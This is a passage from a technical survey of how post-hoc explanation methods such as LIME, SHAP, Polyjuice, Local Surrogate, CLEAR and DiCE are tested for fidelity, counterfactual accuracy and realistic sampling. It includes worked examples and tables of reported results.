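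People were worse at changing the model's output than at predicting it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the need to reason backwards. A weight shows which way to move an attribute, but the reader still has to work out how far. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and the decision tree helped most with the mushrooms.

These weights came from one surrogate for the whole dataset, so the study doesn't test LIME or SHAP in their usual form. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose global explanations because people tend to apply the same rules to every case. If this is true, LIME users may apply a coefficient to inputs where it no longer holds, and a test on a single wine would not reveal this mistake.

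A language model can replace human readers at lower cost. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) had a language model predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5% after a change to the three features with the largest SHAP values. Given the SHAP values, it was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%. Adding a written explanation raised accuracy to 57.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Both conditions included SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether the SHAP values helped.

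Other researchers apply the test to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these explanations with feature attributions written as text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) checks the predictions a language model makes after reading the explanations against those of human participants. It also varies the altered questions, since the result may depend on which ones are used.

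### Choosing changes that contradict SHAP

Hase and Bansal sampled their altered inputs at random within each outcome. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) instead looked for altered sentences that would surprise a reader of a SHAP explanation. Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on pairs of similar sentences to produce fluent rewrites. A user can request a type of change, such as a negation, or mark the words to replace. Wu and colleagues call every rewrite a counterfactual, even if the prediction stays the same. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the explained model does not influence how Polyjuice writes the sentences and is only used to filter them afterwards.

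In the main example, a model judges whether two questions are duplicates and is 98.2% confident that they are. One asks how to help a friend who is in depression, and the other asks the same thing in slightly different words. SHAP gives "friend" a low score, but replacing it with "woman" in one question changes the prediction. SHAP gives "in depression" a high score, but replacing it with "suicidal" leaves the prediction the same.

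To find such cases automatically, Wu and colleagues estimate how much the output really changes when a rewrite alters the word $t$:

$$D(t)=\frac{1}{|G_t|+1}\Bigl(s(t)+\sum_{\hat x\in G_t}\frac{|f(x)-f(\hat x)|}{e(\hat x)}\Bigr)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the word's SHAP value, $G_t$ is the set of rewrites that alter the word, and $e(\hat x)$ is the number of words that the rewrite $\hat x$ changes. Including $s(t)$ in the average reduces the influence of a single extreme rewrite. The surprise is $D(t)-s(t)$. For example, if a word has a SHAP value of 0.02 and three rewrites that alter only this word change the probability by 0.9, 0.6 and 0, then $D(t)$ is 1.52/4 = 0.38 and the surprise is 0.36.

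The program picks the word with the largest positive surprise. From that word's rewrites, it picks the one that changes the output most relative to the SHAP values of the altered words. It also picks the word with the most negative surprise, to find a rewrite that changes highly ranked words but hardly affects the output. SHAP estimates the average effect of masking a word, which is a different change from replacing "friend" with "woman", so a surprising rewrite doesn't prove that SHAP made a mistake.

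Wu and colleagues tested the selection on 13 graduate students with experience in model explanations. For each pair of questions, a student saw the prediction and the SHAP values, and could check the model's response to up to ten rewrites of their own. The student then predicted the model's output on six new rewrites. Two were random Polyjuice rewrites, two were surprising ones chosen by the program, and two were written by other graduate students, who had tried to make them surprising.

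The students were wrong on 45% (± 6 points) of the program's surprising rewrites, the highest error rate of the three and close to guessing. The handwritten examples also had a high error rate, but writing them for just 20 pairs of questions took 1.5 to 2 hours. An independent rater judged that 95% of the program's selections and 85% of the handwritten examples were probably written by a native speaker, so nonsensical sentences don't explain the errors.

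A possible reason is that the students changed words with SHAP values in the top 15% in 84% of their rewrites, so they learned little about the rest of the sentence. They may have focused too narrowly because they saw the scores, but no group worked without SHAP values, and people might concentrate on the same words anyway.

### How common are the surprises?

The 45% error rate applies to rewrites that Wu and colleagues selected for contradicting SHAP, so it doesn't estimate how often SHAP would mislead a reader about an ordinary change. Suppose a reader's expectation fails for only 2% of rewrites and a generator produces 50 rewrites for each pair of questions. If the failures are independent, a search for the most surprising rewrite will find a failure for about 64% of the pairs. Generating more rewrites would raise this percentage without making the explanation worse.

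Hase and Bansal's accuracy figures also depend on which inputs were selected, though less strongly. The model had misclassified half of their original inputs, whereas the model for the census data was wrong in only about 17% of test cases. Balancing the cases makes the test fairer, but people's accuracy at predicting the model in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues measured how often negation changes the prediction of a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one pair of sentences, adding "n't" changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction, but adding "not" didn't. They then generated negations for 895 randomly chosen pairs that the model had correctly classified as neutral. Each form changed the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, so the difference in the first pair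 was not a general pattern. Replacing a word such as "the" with "no" changed it to contradiction in 92.8% of cases, an effect that could not be seen from the first pair alone.

Even those percentages depend on which rewrites Polyjuice tends to produce. For instance, Wu and colleagues noticed that in some contexts it generates negative words slightly more often than positive ones. To estimate how often an explanation misleads people in practice, a researcher would also need to know which changes those people are likely to ask about.

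## Fitting local surrogates to samples near the decision boundary

LIME's explanation of a refused loan may fail a counterfactual test because LIME fitted its surrogate almost entirely to applications that the model also refuses. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding counterfactual samples to the surrogate's training data, or by drawing all the data from around a counterfactual sample. The goal of both methods is to improve sampling coverage, which is how well the samples fill the region that the surrogate must describe, including both sides of the decision boundary.

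### How random sampling misses the boundary

LIME's random samples include counterfactuals only by chance. Suppose the model would approve one in 1,000 of the altered applications. If LIME draws 1,000 of them independently, the probability that they include no approval at all is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If the model would approve one altered application in 1,000, the chance that 5,000 samples contain no approvals is below 1%, but they contain only five on average. Five approvals are far too few to show which of twenty features separates approvals from refusals. If the model would approve only one in 100,000, then 5,000 samples contain no approvals 95% of the time.

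Distance weights make the shortage worse, since samples on the far side of the boundary tend to lie farther from the input. If the five approvals each have a weight of 0.1 and the refusals average 0.5, the approvals make up only about 0.02% of the total weight.

DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists a check for this problem in its catalogue of evaluation measures. A LIME explanation counts as valid only if enough of the altered samples belong to the target or opposite class to allow a reliable fit. The catalogue sets no minimum, but an explainer could easily report how many samples fell on each side of the decision boundary.

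Sampling from a wider area produces more crossings, but they may come from a part of the boundary that is irrelevant to the applicant. By default, LIME centres its samples for tabular data on the training average, though it can centre them on the input instead. If an applicant's income is three standard deviations above average and LIME's binning of numerical features is turned off, only about 0.6% of the samples will have an income within half a standard deviation of the applicant's, compared with 38% when LIME centres the samples on the applicant.

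LIME's default weights do little to focus the surrogate on nearby samples. The kernel width, measured in standard deviations, is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, so it grows in proportion to the typical distance between samples. For an applicant with average values on every feature, a sample at a typical distance gets a weight of about 0.41, regardless of the number of features.

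### Probabilities and saturated outputs

LIME normally fits the model's probabilities rather than its predicted classes, which makes it less of a problem if no samples cross the decision boundary. If the probability of approval rises from 0.10 to 0.30 as income increases, LIME can give income a positive coefficient even though the model rejects every sample.

This works particularly well for a logistic regression. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, the probability changes with that feature at the rate $p(1-p)w_j$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the ratios between the slopes are the same at the input as at the boundary.

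The method fails when the output is saturated, meaning it stays almost constant near 0 or 1. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, so the slopes are 250 times smaller, and slight irregularities in the model can hide them. A random forest can saturate completely. If every tree votes to refuse every sampled application, all the outputs are exactly zero, and so are all the surrogate's coefficients. An auditor who can see only approvals and refusals has the same problem with any model.

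If the model is not linear, LIME can identify the wrong features even when the probabilities are unsaturated. The probability may depend on income for applicants like this one but on debt closer to the boundary. LIME would then correctly describe the slope near the applicant but miss the change that reverses the decision.

### Local Surrogate

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) demonstrate the problem in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, using 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest on these points and used LIME to explain its predictions at three places. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each place, but LIME's three linear boundaries had similar slopes and followed the overall division between the crescents.

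LIME's samples covered both crescents, so a shortage of crossings can't explain this result. Laugel and colleagues argue that features that influence predictions across the whole dataset hid the ones that matter only in a small area. In a decision tree, for example, a feature near the root affects most predictions while one near the leaves affects only a few, so samples from everywhere mostly reflect the features near the root.

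Their method, Local Surrogate, finds the boundary before it draws the samples.

1. Search: generate points in spheres of growing radius around the input until the model gives one of them a different class.
2. Sample: draw points uniformly from a ball around the point found.
3. Query: record the model's prediction for each of them.
4. Fit: train the linear surrogate on these points.

If the decision boundary is fairly flat inside the ball, about half of the samples fall on each side, even if samples drawn around the input rarely cross the boundary. The procedure does not check whether the samples are realistic.

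To compare Local Surrogate with LIME, Laugel and colleagues define local fidelity as

$$\mathrm{LocalFid}(x,s_x)=\mathrm{Acc}_{x_i\in\mathcal{V}_x}\bigl(b(x_i),s_x(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is the model, $s_x$ is the surrogate for input $x$, and $\mathcal{V}_x$ is a ball around $x$ from which they draw new test points uniformly. The radius of the ball is a fraction of the distance from $x$ to the farthest point in the dataset. $\mathrm{Acc}$ can be any measure of accuracy, and they use the AUC. This is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random point from the positive class than to a random point from the negative class, so guessing scores 0.5.

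The AUC of a linear surrogate depends only on the ratios between its coefficients, so doubling every coefficient or changing the constant doesn't affect it. This makes AUC a reasonable test of feature scores, but a surrogate with a perfect AUC can still put the boundary in the wrong place.

The other four datasets concern breast cancer, credit-card defaults, tennis matches and the popularity of online news. The model was a random forest each time. Retuned LIME has a narrower kernel, which Laugel and colleagues optimised for each dataset.

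| Dataset | LIME | Retuned LIME | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The caption of the published table gives a test radius of 0.05 for all five datasets, but the text gives 0.2 for half-moons and 0.05 for the other four. The half-moons row may therefore not be comparable with the others.

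Laugel and colleagues report gains of 0.08 to 0.18, but this range applies only to the comparison with LIME using its default kernel. Compared with retuned LIME, Local Surrogate gained 0.01 on half-moons and 0.09 to 0.15 on the other datasets. A narrower kernel solved most of the problem on half-moons, which has only two features, but hardly helped on the other datasets, which have more.

The gains on those four datasets are large, but the measure may favour Local Surrogate. The AUC is undefined if all the test points belong to one class, and a ball with a radius of 0.05 will often contain no boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small to reach the boundary, and leave this problem to later work. If the averages mainly include inputs close to the boundary, we can learn little from them about other inputs.

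Local Surrogate and LIME also differ in more than their sampling. In the published outline, Local Surrogate fits its surrogate to the classifier's predicted classes, whereas LIME fits its surrogate to probabilities. Part of Local Surrogate's gain may come from fitting to the same classes that the test uses.

### CLEAR

A surrogate can separate the classes well and still be wrong about how much a feature has to change to reverse a decision. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) therefore tests whether the surrogate predicts the size of that change. The paper follows the philosopher James Woodward, who held that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

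Their system, CLEAR, works as follows:

1. It moves one feature at a time away from its original value in regular steps, within a permitted range, until the predicted class changes.
2. It generates 50,000 synthetic points and queries the model on all of them. Numerical values come from a uniform distribution, and categories appear as often as in the training data.
3. It selects about 200 of these points as the surrogate's training set. The algorithm divides the model's probabilities into three bands, with the middle one around the boundary, and takes equal numbers of the points nearest to the input from each band.
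4. It fits a regression that must pass through the input, so the surrogate's output there equals the model's.
5. It uses the regression to predict the changes found in the first step and reports the errors.

The regression can include squares of features and products of two features. Users can vary the number and type of terms and see how the errors change. CLEAR can also add the counterfactuals from the first step to the training set, with a weight of 10 each, while the other points have a weight of 1. The counterfactuals then act as soft constraints, pulling the regression towards the right values without forcing it to match them.

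Requiring the regression to pass through the input makes the surrogate match the model's probability there, which LIME's surrogate often fails to do. In a tutorial example on iris flowers, White and d'Avila Garcez found that the two differed by more than 0.4 in about 20% of LIME's explanations. Much smaller errors also matter. If the model's probability is 0.40 and the surrogate's is 0.48, the surrogate's has to rise by only 0.02 to reach 0.5, while the model's has to rise by 0.10.

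### A worked case of counterfactual fidelity

Let $\delta_f$ be the smallest change to feature $f$ alone that changes the model's class, and let $\hat\delta_f$ be the change that the regression predicts. The counterfactual fidelity error is

$$\bigl|\hat\delta_f-\delta_f\bigr|$$

One of White and d'Avila Garcez's examples uses a dataset on diabetes among Pima Indians. A neural network gave a patient a 0.72 probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose level was 0.24 on a standardised scale, and the network changed its prediction when the level fell to −1.08, so the actual change was −1.32.

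In CLEAR's regression, the coefficient of glucose was 0.23, and glucose appeared in no other term. Under this regression, glucose would have to fall by 0.22/0.23, or about 0.96, to lower the output from 0.72 to 0.50. That gives an estimated level of −0.72, at which the network would still predict diabetes. The error is 1.32 − 0.96, or 0.36. White and dAvila Garcez print 0.37, presumably because they rounded the other figures afterwards.

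For a batch of inputs, they report the share of errors below 0.25, counting only changes that keep the feature within its range in the training data. In the example, the errors for body-mass index and age were 0.17 and 0.18, so CLEAR passed on two of the three features.

White and d'Avila Garcez scored CLEAR and LIME on 100 test inputs from each of five datasets and repeated this 20 times with new synthetic points. They gave LIME 15,000 samples, turned off its binning and tried several kernel widths.

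| Share of errors below 0.25 | Adult | Iris | Pima | Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR without added counterfactuals | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR with added counterfactuals | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

Without the added counterfactuals, CLEAR beat LIME by 54 percentage points on Adult, 50 on Iris, 37 on Pima, 27 on Credit and 40 on breast cancer. Adding them increased its lead by another 16 to 27 points on every dataset except Adult, where it made no difference.

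Ordinary measures of fit would have missed most of LIME's errors. On Credit, LIME's surrogates had an average adjusted $R^2$ of about 0.7 and classified over 94% of the test inputs correctly, yet only 12% of their predicted changes were accurate enough. CLEAR can have the same problem. In one run on Adult that didn't force the regression through the input, adjusted $R^2$ averaged 0.97 and classification accuracy was 98%, but only 59% of the predicted changes were accurate enough.

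### Where CLEAR's advantage comes from

CLEAR differs from LIME in its sampling, its constraint at the input and its more flexible regression, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better sampling. White and d'Avila Garcez investigated this by changing one setting at a time. Fidelity fell when they replaced the balanced training set with the points nearest to the input. It also fell when they removed all squares and products, but CLEAR still did much better than LIME.

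The number of terms mattered most on Adult. When the limit was lowered from 14 terms to eight, CLEAR's score without added counterfactuals fell from 80% to 35%, not far above LIME's 26%. On breast cancer it fell only from 54% to 43%, while LIME scored 14%. The sampling and the constraint at the input may therefore explain most of CLEAR's gain over LIME on breast cancer but little of it on Adult. A limit of eight is especially restrictive on Adult because each of its five categorical features can require several terms.

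A regression with 14 terms, some of them products, is also harder to read than a short list of feature scores. CLEAR lets the user fix the less interesting features at their current values, which reduces the equation to the remaining features. It can also drop terms and report how much this lowers fidelity.

White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that LIME was never meant to predict counterfactual changes. They reply that the measure is appropriate if one agrees that a satisfactory explanation must answer what-if questions. But as with the earlier counterfactual tests, low scores don't show that LIME's coefficients misrepresent average effects.

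CLEAR's optional step trains the regression on the same counterfactuals that supply the correct answers in the test, a second difficulty that their reply doesn't address. On Pima, CLEAR added about three counterfactuals to each training set, and these had as much influence as 30 ordinary points among 230. The 99.8% score on Iris therefore shows mainly that the regression can fit points it was trained on. The scores without added counterfactuals are the fairer comparison, and CLEAR still leads by a wide margin on those.

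Even those scores are somewhat biased towards CLEAR, because White and d'Avila Garcez compared several configurations on the measure and reported the best one. A stricter test would use other kinds of counterfactuals, such as those that change two features at once. If adding the single-feature counterfactuals also improved predictions for these, the regression would have captured something about the boundary between the added points.

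Adding the known counterfactuals when fitting the regression is reasonable for the person who receives the explanation, because CLEAR also reports those counterfactuals and a regression that contradicted them would be confusing. The only objection is to treating the regression's agreement with them as evidence that it is right elsewhere.

### Using DiCE's counterfactuals as the surrogate

A few counterfactuals can also serve as a surrogate without fitting a regression. Mothilal and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour rule that gives a new point the class of the closest example among the original input and up to ten DiCE counterfactuals. The rule stands in for a person who sees the examples and guesses how the model treats similar cases.

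They tested it on 1,000 random points around each input, with numerical features kept within a ball of radius 0.5, 1 or 2 times the median absolute deviation (MAD). For comparison, they used LIME's linear surrogate, fitted to 5,000 samples, as a classifier. They measured F1 for the counterfactual class, which combines precision (the share of points assigned to that class that belong to it) and recall (the share of points in that class that are assigned to it).

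On Adult-Income, with four counterfactuals and a radius of 0.5 MAD, DiCE had an F1 score of 0.44 and LIME 0.19. DiCE also did better in most other settings, but on LendingClub with ten counterfactuals and the same radius, its low recall brought its F1 below LIME's. Its precision was still much higher, at 0.61 against 0.19. LIME assigned most of the points to the counterfactual class, so it correctly identified more of the points in that class but also mislabeled many others.

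An F1 of 0.44 is still low. The test is also less local than it seems, because the radius limits only the numerical features, while the categorical ones take random values. Six of the eight features in Adult-Income are categorical, so a test point "near" a young unmarried nurse could have a different sex, occupation, education and marital status. LIME may classify such points poorly and still describe the model well for people who resemble the nurse.

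A nearest-neighbour rule with one counterfactual also puts the boundary halfway between that point and the input, which is often the wrong place. If the model's boundary is at a distance of 1 from the input and the counterfactual is just beyond it, at 1.01, the rule puts the boundary at about 0.5. A counterfactual at a distance of 2 would give the right answer. The closest counterfactual is therefore a poor choice for this rule, although it is a good centre for Local Surrogate, which draws new samples around it on both sides of the model's boundary.

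DiCE's diversity term probably contributed little to the result. Counterfactuals generated without it gave similar F1 scores except on LendingClub, and two counterfactuals seemed enough for a reasonable approximation. Its practical advantage was that it could supply more distinct counterfactuals when the other methods ran out.

### Does the boundary explain the input?

A surrogate that describes a point on the boundary may not explain the decision about the applicant. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared six methods and found no agreement on what "local" means. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki had all worked on Local Surrogate, so the paper partly criticizes their own earlier approach. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave open how large the ball around the boundary point should be, and warn that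 a single boundary point may not be enough.

White and d'Avila Garcez argue that the relevant neighbourhood extends from the input to just beyond the nearest parts of the boundary, even when the boundary is far away, because an explanation has to show why the model didn't give a different answer. This neighbourhood suits an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan, but it works less well for someone who asks why the score was 0.72 and not 0.65, because that answer depends on how the model behaves close to the input.

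Local Surrogate moves even further from the input. Two refused applicants with the same nearest boundary point will get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if one is barely below the threshold and the other is far below it. The surrogate may even misclassify the second applicant, who lies outside its training region. CLEAR avoids this by making the regression pass through the input.

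The choice of boundary point can change an explanation completely. Suppose a bank approves anyone with either a high income or a low debt. A refused applicant needs to raise income by 1.0 standard deviation or reduce debt by 1.1. Local Surrogate finds the income boundary because it is slightly closer. If it samples within a radius of 0.3 around that boundary point, the debt boundary lies outside the sampled region, and debt gets a coefficient of about zero. If the bank rescales debt so that the required reduction counts as 0.9, the surrogate will give all the weight to debt, although the model hasn't changed.

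CLEAR finds both routes to approval because it searches along each feature separately. But if the bank requires both a high income and a low debt, and the applicant has neither, changing either one alone doesn't change the decision. CLEAR's search then finds no counterfactuals to use in its fidelity score. Local Surrogate can handle this case because its search changes all the features together. The search ends near the corner where both requirements hold, and the samples there show that both features matter.

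Using several boundary points would help with both banks. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding counterfactuals that change more than one feature. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate one group of points with the input's class and another with a different class, then learns rules from them. Poyiadzi and colleagues, who review LORE among other methods, note that it explores more of the boundary than Local Surrogate does, but that it is still unclear what "local" means for LORE.

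Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. In their example, a customer who is refused credit may want to know how similar successful applicants differ, while a regulator looks for signs of discrimination. A surrogate fitted near the closest boundary point could help the customer, but it might miss discrimination elsewhere on the boundary. Local fidelity scores can't be used to decide which neighbourhood is right, because the neighbourhood has to be chosen before they can be calculated.

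### Sampling the neighbourhood directly

Some variants of LIME improve the surrogate without searching for counterfactuals. LEMON, for instance, draws all its samples from the neighbourhood of the input instead of relying on distance weights.

This matters more as the number of features grows. If two features have independent standard normal distributions, about 39% of samples fall within a distance of 1 from the centre. With fifteen features, only about one in four million does. A LIME user who narrows the kernel to that distance has almost no useful samples left. This probably explains why retuning LIME worked on the two-feature half-moons data but barely helped on Laugel and colleagues' larger datasets.

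LEMON picks a random direction from the input and then a distance $r$, with a probability density proportional to

$$K(r)\,r^{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $K(r)$ is the weight that the chosen kernel gives to a point at distance $r$. The factor $r^{n-1}$ accounts for there being more space at larger distances. The samples then follow the desired distribution and need no further weights.

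This gives the surrogate much more information about the model's behaviour near the input, but the samples may not cross the decision boundary. If the boundary is 2 units from the input and LEMON samples within 1 unit, every sample will have the same class. LEMON is therefore better suited to explaining the model's score near the input, while Local Surrogate and CLEAR are better suited to explaining what would reverse the decision.

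### Choosing samples by experimental design

Random samples also waste queries, which matters when the model is slow or expensive to run. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) choose the sample points using optimal experimental design, which seeks the most informative measurements for a fixed number of measurements. Their criterion, D-optimality, selects the points that give the most precise joint estimate of the surrogate's coefficients. With a single feature, this gives two points at equal distances on either side of the input. Stadler et al. create further samples by adding a little random noise to the selected points.

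Stadler and colleagues compared their method with LIME at 11 points on a one-feature regression problem, a fifth-degree polynomial. They gave each method ten samples per explanation and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their method had a lower weighted squared error than LIME at ten points, by amounts ranging from less than 0.1% to 21%. At the remaining point, at the edge of the data, its error was 35% higher.

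The method is intended for large models, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiment has no classes and therefore no decision boundary, and it uses only one feature, so it doesn't show how well the method works with twenty. Stadler and colleagues also chose the kernel widths by running LIME repeatedly, which they acknowledge would be unsuitable for a model that takes a lot of compute to run.

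Even a perfect design of this kind wouldn't move samples towards the decision boundary, because it depends only on the kernel and the form of the surrogate, and one can calculate it before querying the model. A counterfactual search instead uses each of the model's outputs to decide where to sample next. The design may well reduce the number of queries needed to estimate a slope.

### Changing the surrogate instead

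A linear surrogate can be too simple to achieve high fidelity, even when the samples cover the right area. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from the locality problem, in which fidelity is reduced because the samples don't represent the local decision boundary.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a neural decision tree. The method fits a decision tree to LIME's samples and converts the tree into a small neural network with the same structure. The network turns each abrupt split, such as income above or below £30,000, into a gradual transition. Training then adjusts the splits and leaf values to match the model being explained more closely, giving the most weight to samples near the input.

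They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets and measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The new surrogate beat both a linear one and an ordinary tree on seven datasets. On California Housing, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.30 for the linear surrogate and 0.89 for the ordinary tree. But on Ames Housing, the linear surrogate scored 0.87 and the new one 0.71, so a more flexible surrogate doesn't always do better.

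The new surrogate's flexibility also made some explanations less stable. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input was 0.82 with the new surrogate and 0.98 with the linear one. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the extra variation may help users find a more faithful explanation. But a user who runs the explainer once can't tell whether the result is one of the more faithful ones.

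Their fidelity scores come from altered samples around each input, and the definition doesn't specify whether these must be new or can be the ones used to train the surrogate. A flexible surrogate has an advantage on its own training samples, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

A better surrogate doesn't help if no samples cross the decision boundary. If the model's output is saturated at zero for every sample, a tree, a neural tree and a linear model will all learn the same constant, and $R^2$ will be undefined because the outputs don't vary.

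## What goes wrong when samples are unlike the data

Even with plenty of samples on both sides of the decision boundary, a surrogate can describe behaviour that no applicant will ever encounter. CLEAR, Local Surrogate and SHAP in its usual form don't check whether their samples are realistic.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data. If no 20-year-old in the data has thirty years in the same job, the model can return any probability for such a person without changing its training error. Its output depends on the type of model and partly on chance. A linear model extends its straight line, a decision tree reuses the value of whichever leaf the person lands in, and a neural network can behave in ways nobody intended.

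Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, describe how much a model can change without affecting its predictions on real data. For example, if two features are equal for every real applicant, $x_1-x_2$ is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to a model doesn't change the predictions for those applicants. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1-2x_2$ therefore make the same prediction as one another for each real applicant. But when SHAP fills in unknown features independently, it scores each feature of a linear model by multiplying the feature's coefficient by its distance from the average. For an applicant one unit above average on both features, the scores for the three models are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2).

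Features are often correlated, and in some kinds of data they are almost never independent. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of attribution methods, applies SHAP to Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection. It warns that filling in the variables independently will typically produce off-manifold states, as it would for most systems that evolve over time. If an explainer relies on unrealistic samples, someone can also build a model that makes its explanations misleading.

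### An example with two incomes

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income this year, $x_1$, and last year, $x_2$. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The two incomes differ by more than 0.5 for only about one applicant in 2,500. The bank approves anyone with a positive score, and its model happens to compute

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1 & \text{if } |x_1-x_2|\le 0.5\\ x_2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

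The second line is an accident, and the training data contained almost no examples that could have corrected it. For nearly every real applicant, the score is this year's income.

Suppose a refused applicant has both incomes at −1. If a tester raises last year's income to +1, the score rises to +1 and the model approves the applicant. Changing only this year's income can't lead to approval, because any value above zero makes the gap too large and the model then uses last year's income. The tester therefore concludes that last year's income was necessary for the refusal and this year's was not, although the model based the refusal on this year's.

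A more realistic change gives a different result. If both incomes are −0.2, raising this year's to 0.1 reverses the refusal, but raising last year's to 0.1 does not. Either change leaves a gap of 0.3 between the two incomes, and about 3% of real applicants have a larger gap.

The error also affects surrogates. If LIME draws the two incomes independently, they differ by more than 0.5 in 72% of its samples. When all samples are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate has a coefficient of 0.01 for this year's income and 0.99 for last year's. It reproduces 98% of the variation in the model's outputs on those samples, so the usual fidelity score would not reveal the problem. If SHAP fills in the unknown income independently, it gives nearly the same result for the applicant at −1, with scores of −0.02 for this year's income and −0.98 for last year's.

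LIME's distance weights would help only if the kernel were narrow enough to exclude most of the impossible pairs. Gruber warns that unrealistic samples near the input can distort a surrogate even when its reported fit is good. Gruber did not encounter this problem in practice, and attributes its absence to models being well regularised where data are sparse. However, Gruber's experiments measured whether repeated runs of LIME gave similar coefficients, and in the income example repeated runs would all give the same wrong answer.

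### How splicing creates outliers

Frye and colleagues measured the damage to SHAP with synthetic data for which they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 numerical features. For 99% of the points, each feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features copied the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a model that detects unusual points, and it classified every point correctly.

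An outlier stands out because its first five features disagree with its other features. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest Shapley values. They repeated the experiment using noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. With off-manifold Shapley values, which are computed by filling in the unknown features from randomly chosen data points, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at 0.15. With on-manifold values, which are computed by filling in the unknown features to fit the known ones, the error rate was far lower at every noise level.

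The off-manifold errors come from splicing, which joins part of one data point to part of another. For example, an outlier might have its first five features close to 1 and its other fifteen close to 0. To find out what features 6 to 10 contribute, SHAP keeps their zeros and copies the other fifteen features from a random point. About half the time, that point is almost all ones. The result has five zeros and fifteen ones, so it looks like an outlier even though the zeros SHAP kept are normal. The isolation forest flags many of these spliced points, so SHAP credits features 6 to 10 with an anomaly that the splicing created.

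The on-manifold calculation avoids this. When features 6 to 10 are all 0, the hidden variable is almost certainly 0, so the calculation fills in zeros for nearly all the other features too. The forest is then evaluated at an ordinary point, and features 6 to 10 get little credit.

Under the strict scoring rule, an explanation that ranks four of the five features correctly still counts as wrong. In one outlier, feature 7 ranked above three of the right features, but the explanation still had some value. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their data, which gave the on-manifold calculation an advantage it would not have with a bank's records.

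A more basic problem is that the known answer may not describe the model. That answer comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, and the forest's perfect accuracy shows only that the forest agrees with the data on real points. If the forest also reacts strongly to spliced points, off-manifold Shapley values may describe its behaviour correctly. The experiment does show that these values are a poor guide to why a real point is an outlier, which is what most users of an outlier detector want to know.

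### Counterfactuals with no link to the training data

Unrealistic inputs can also mislead when the explanation is itself a counterfactual. A random forest may approve applicants in a small region where the training data contains no approved applicants, while refusing everyone around it. A counterfactual search can end there. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that a doctor given such an explanation by a diagnostic tool would be relying on a quirk of the model rather than on any medical case.

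They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same predicted class without crossing the decision boundary. Since a program can't check every point on a path, they replace the path with a chain of points. Consecutive points must be less than $\epsilon$ apart, and the model must assign all the points to the same class.

Their procedure estimates how many unjustified counterfactuals lie near an input.

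1. Set the search area: find the nearest training case that the model correctly assigns to the other class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Sample: fill the ball with random points and keep those that the model assigns to the other class.
3. Link: join points less than $\epsilon$ apart into groups. The group that contains the training case is justified.
4. Widen: extend the search to the next nearest training case of that class, and repeat until every remaining group has joined a training case or stopped growing. Groups that never join one are unjustified.

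The samples have to be dense. With too few points, the procedure can miss a small pocket, and a large $\epsilon$ can let a chain jump across the boundary. Laugel and colleagues applied the procedure to the test cases of four datasets. They used random forests with 200 trees and, for Boston Housing, also a support vector machine.

| Dataset and model | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
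|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston Housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
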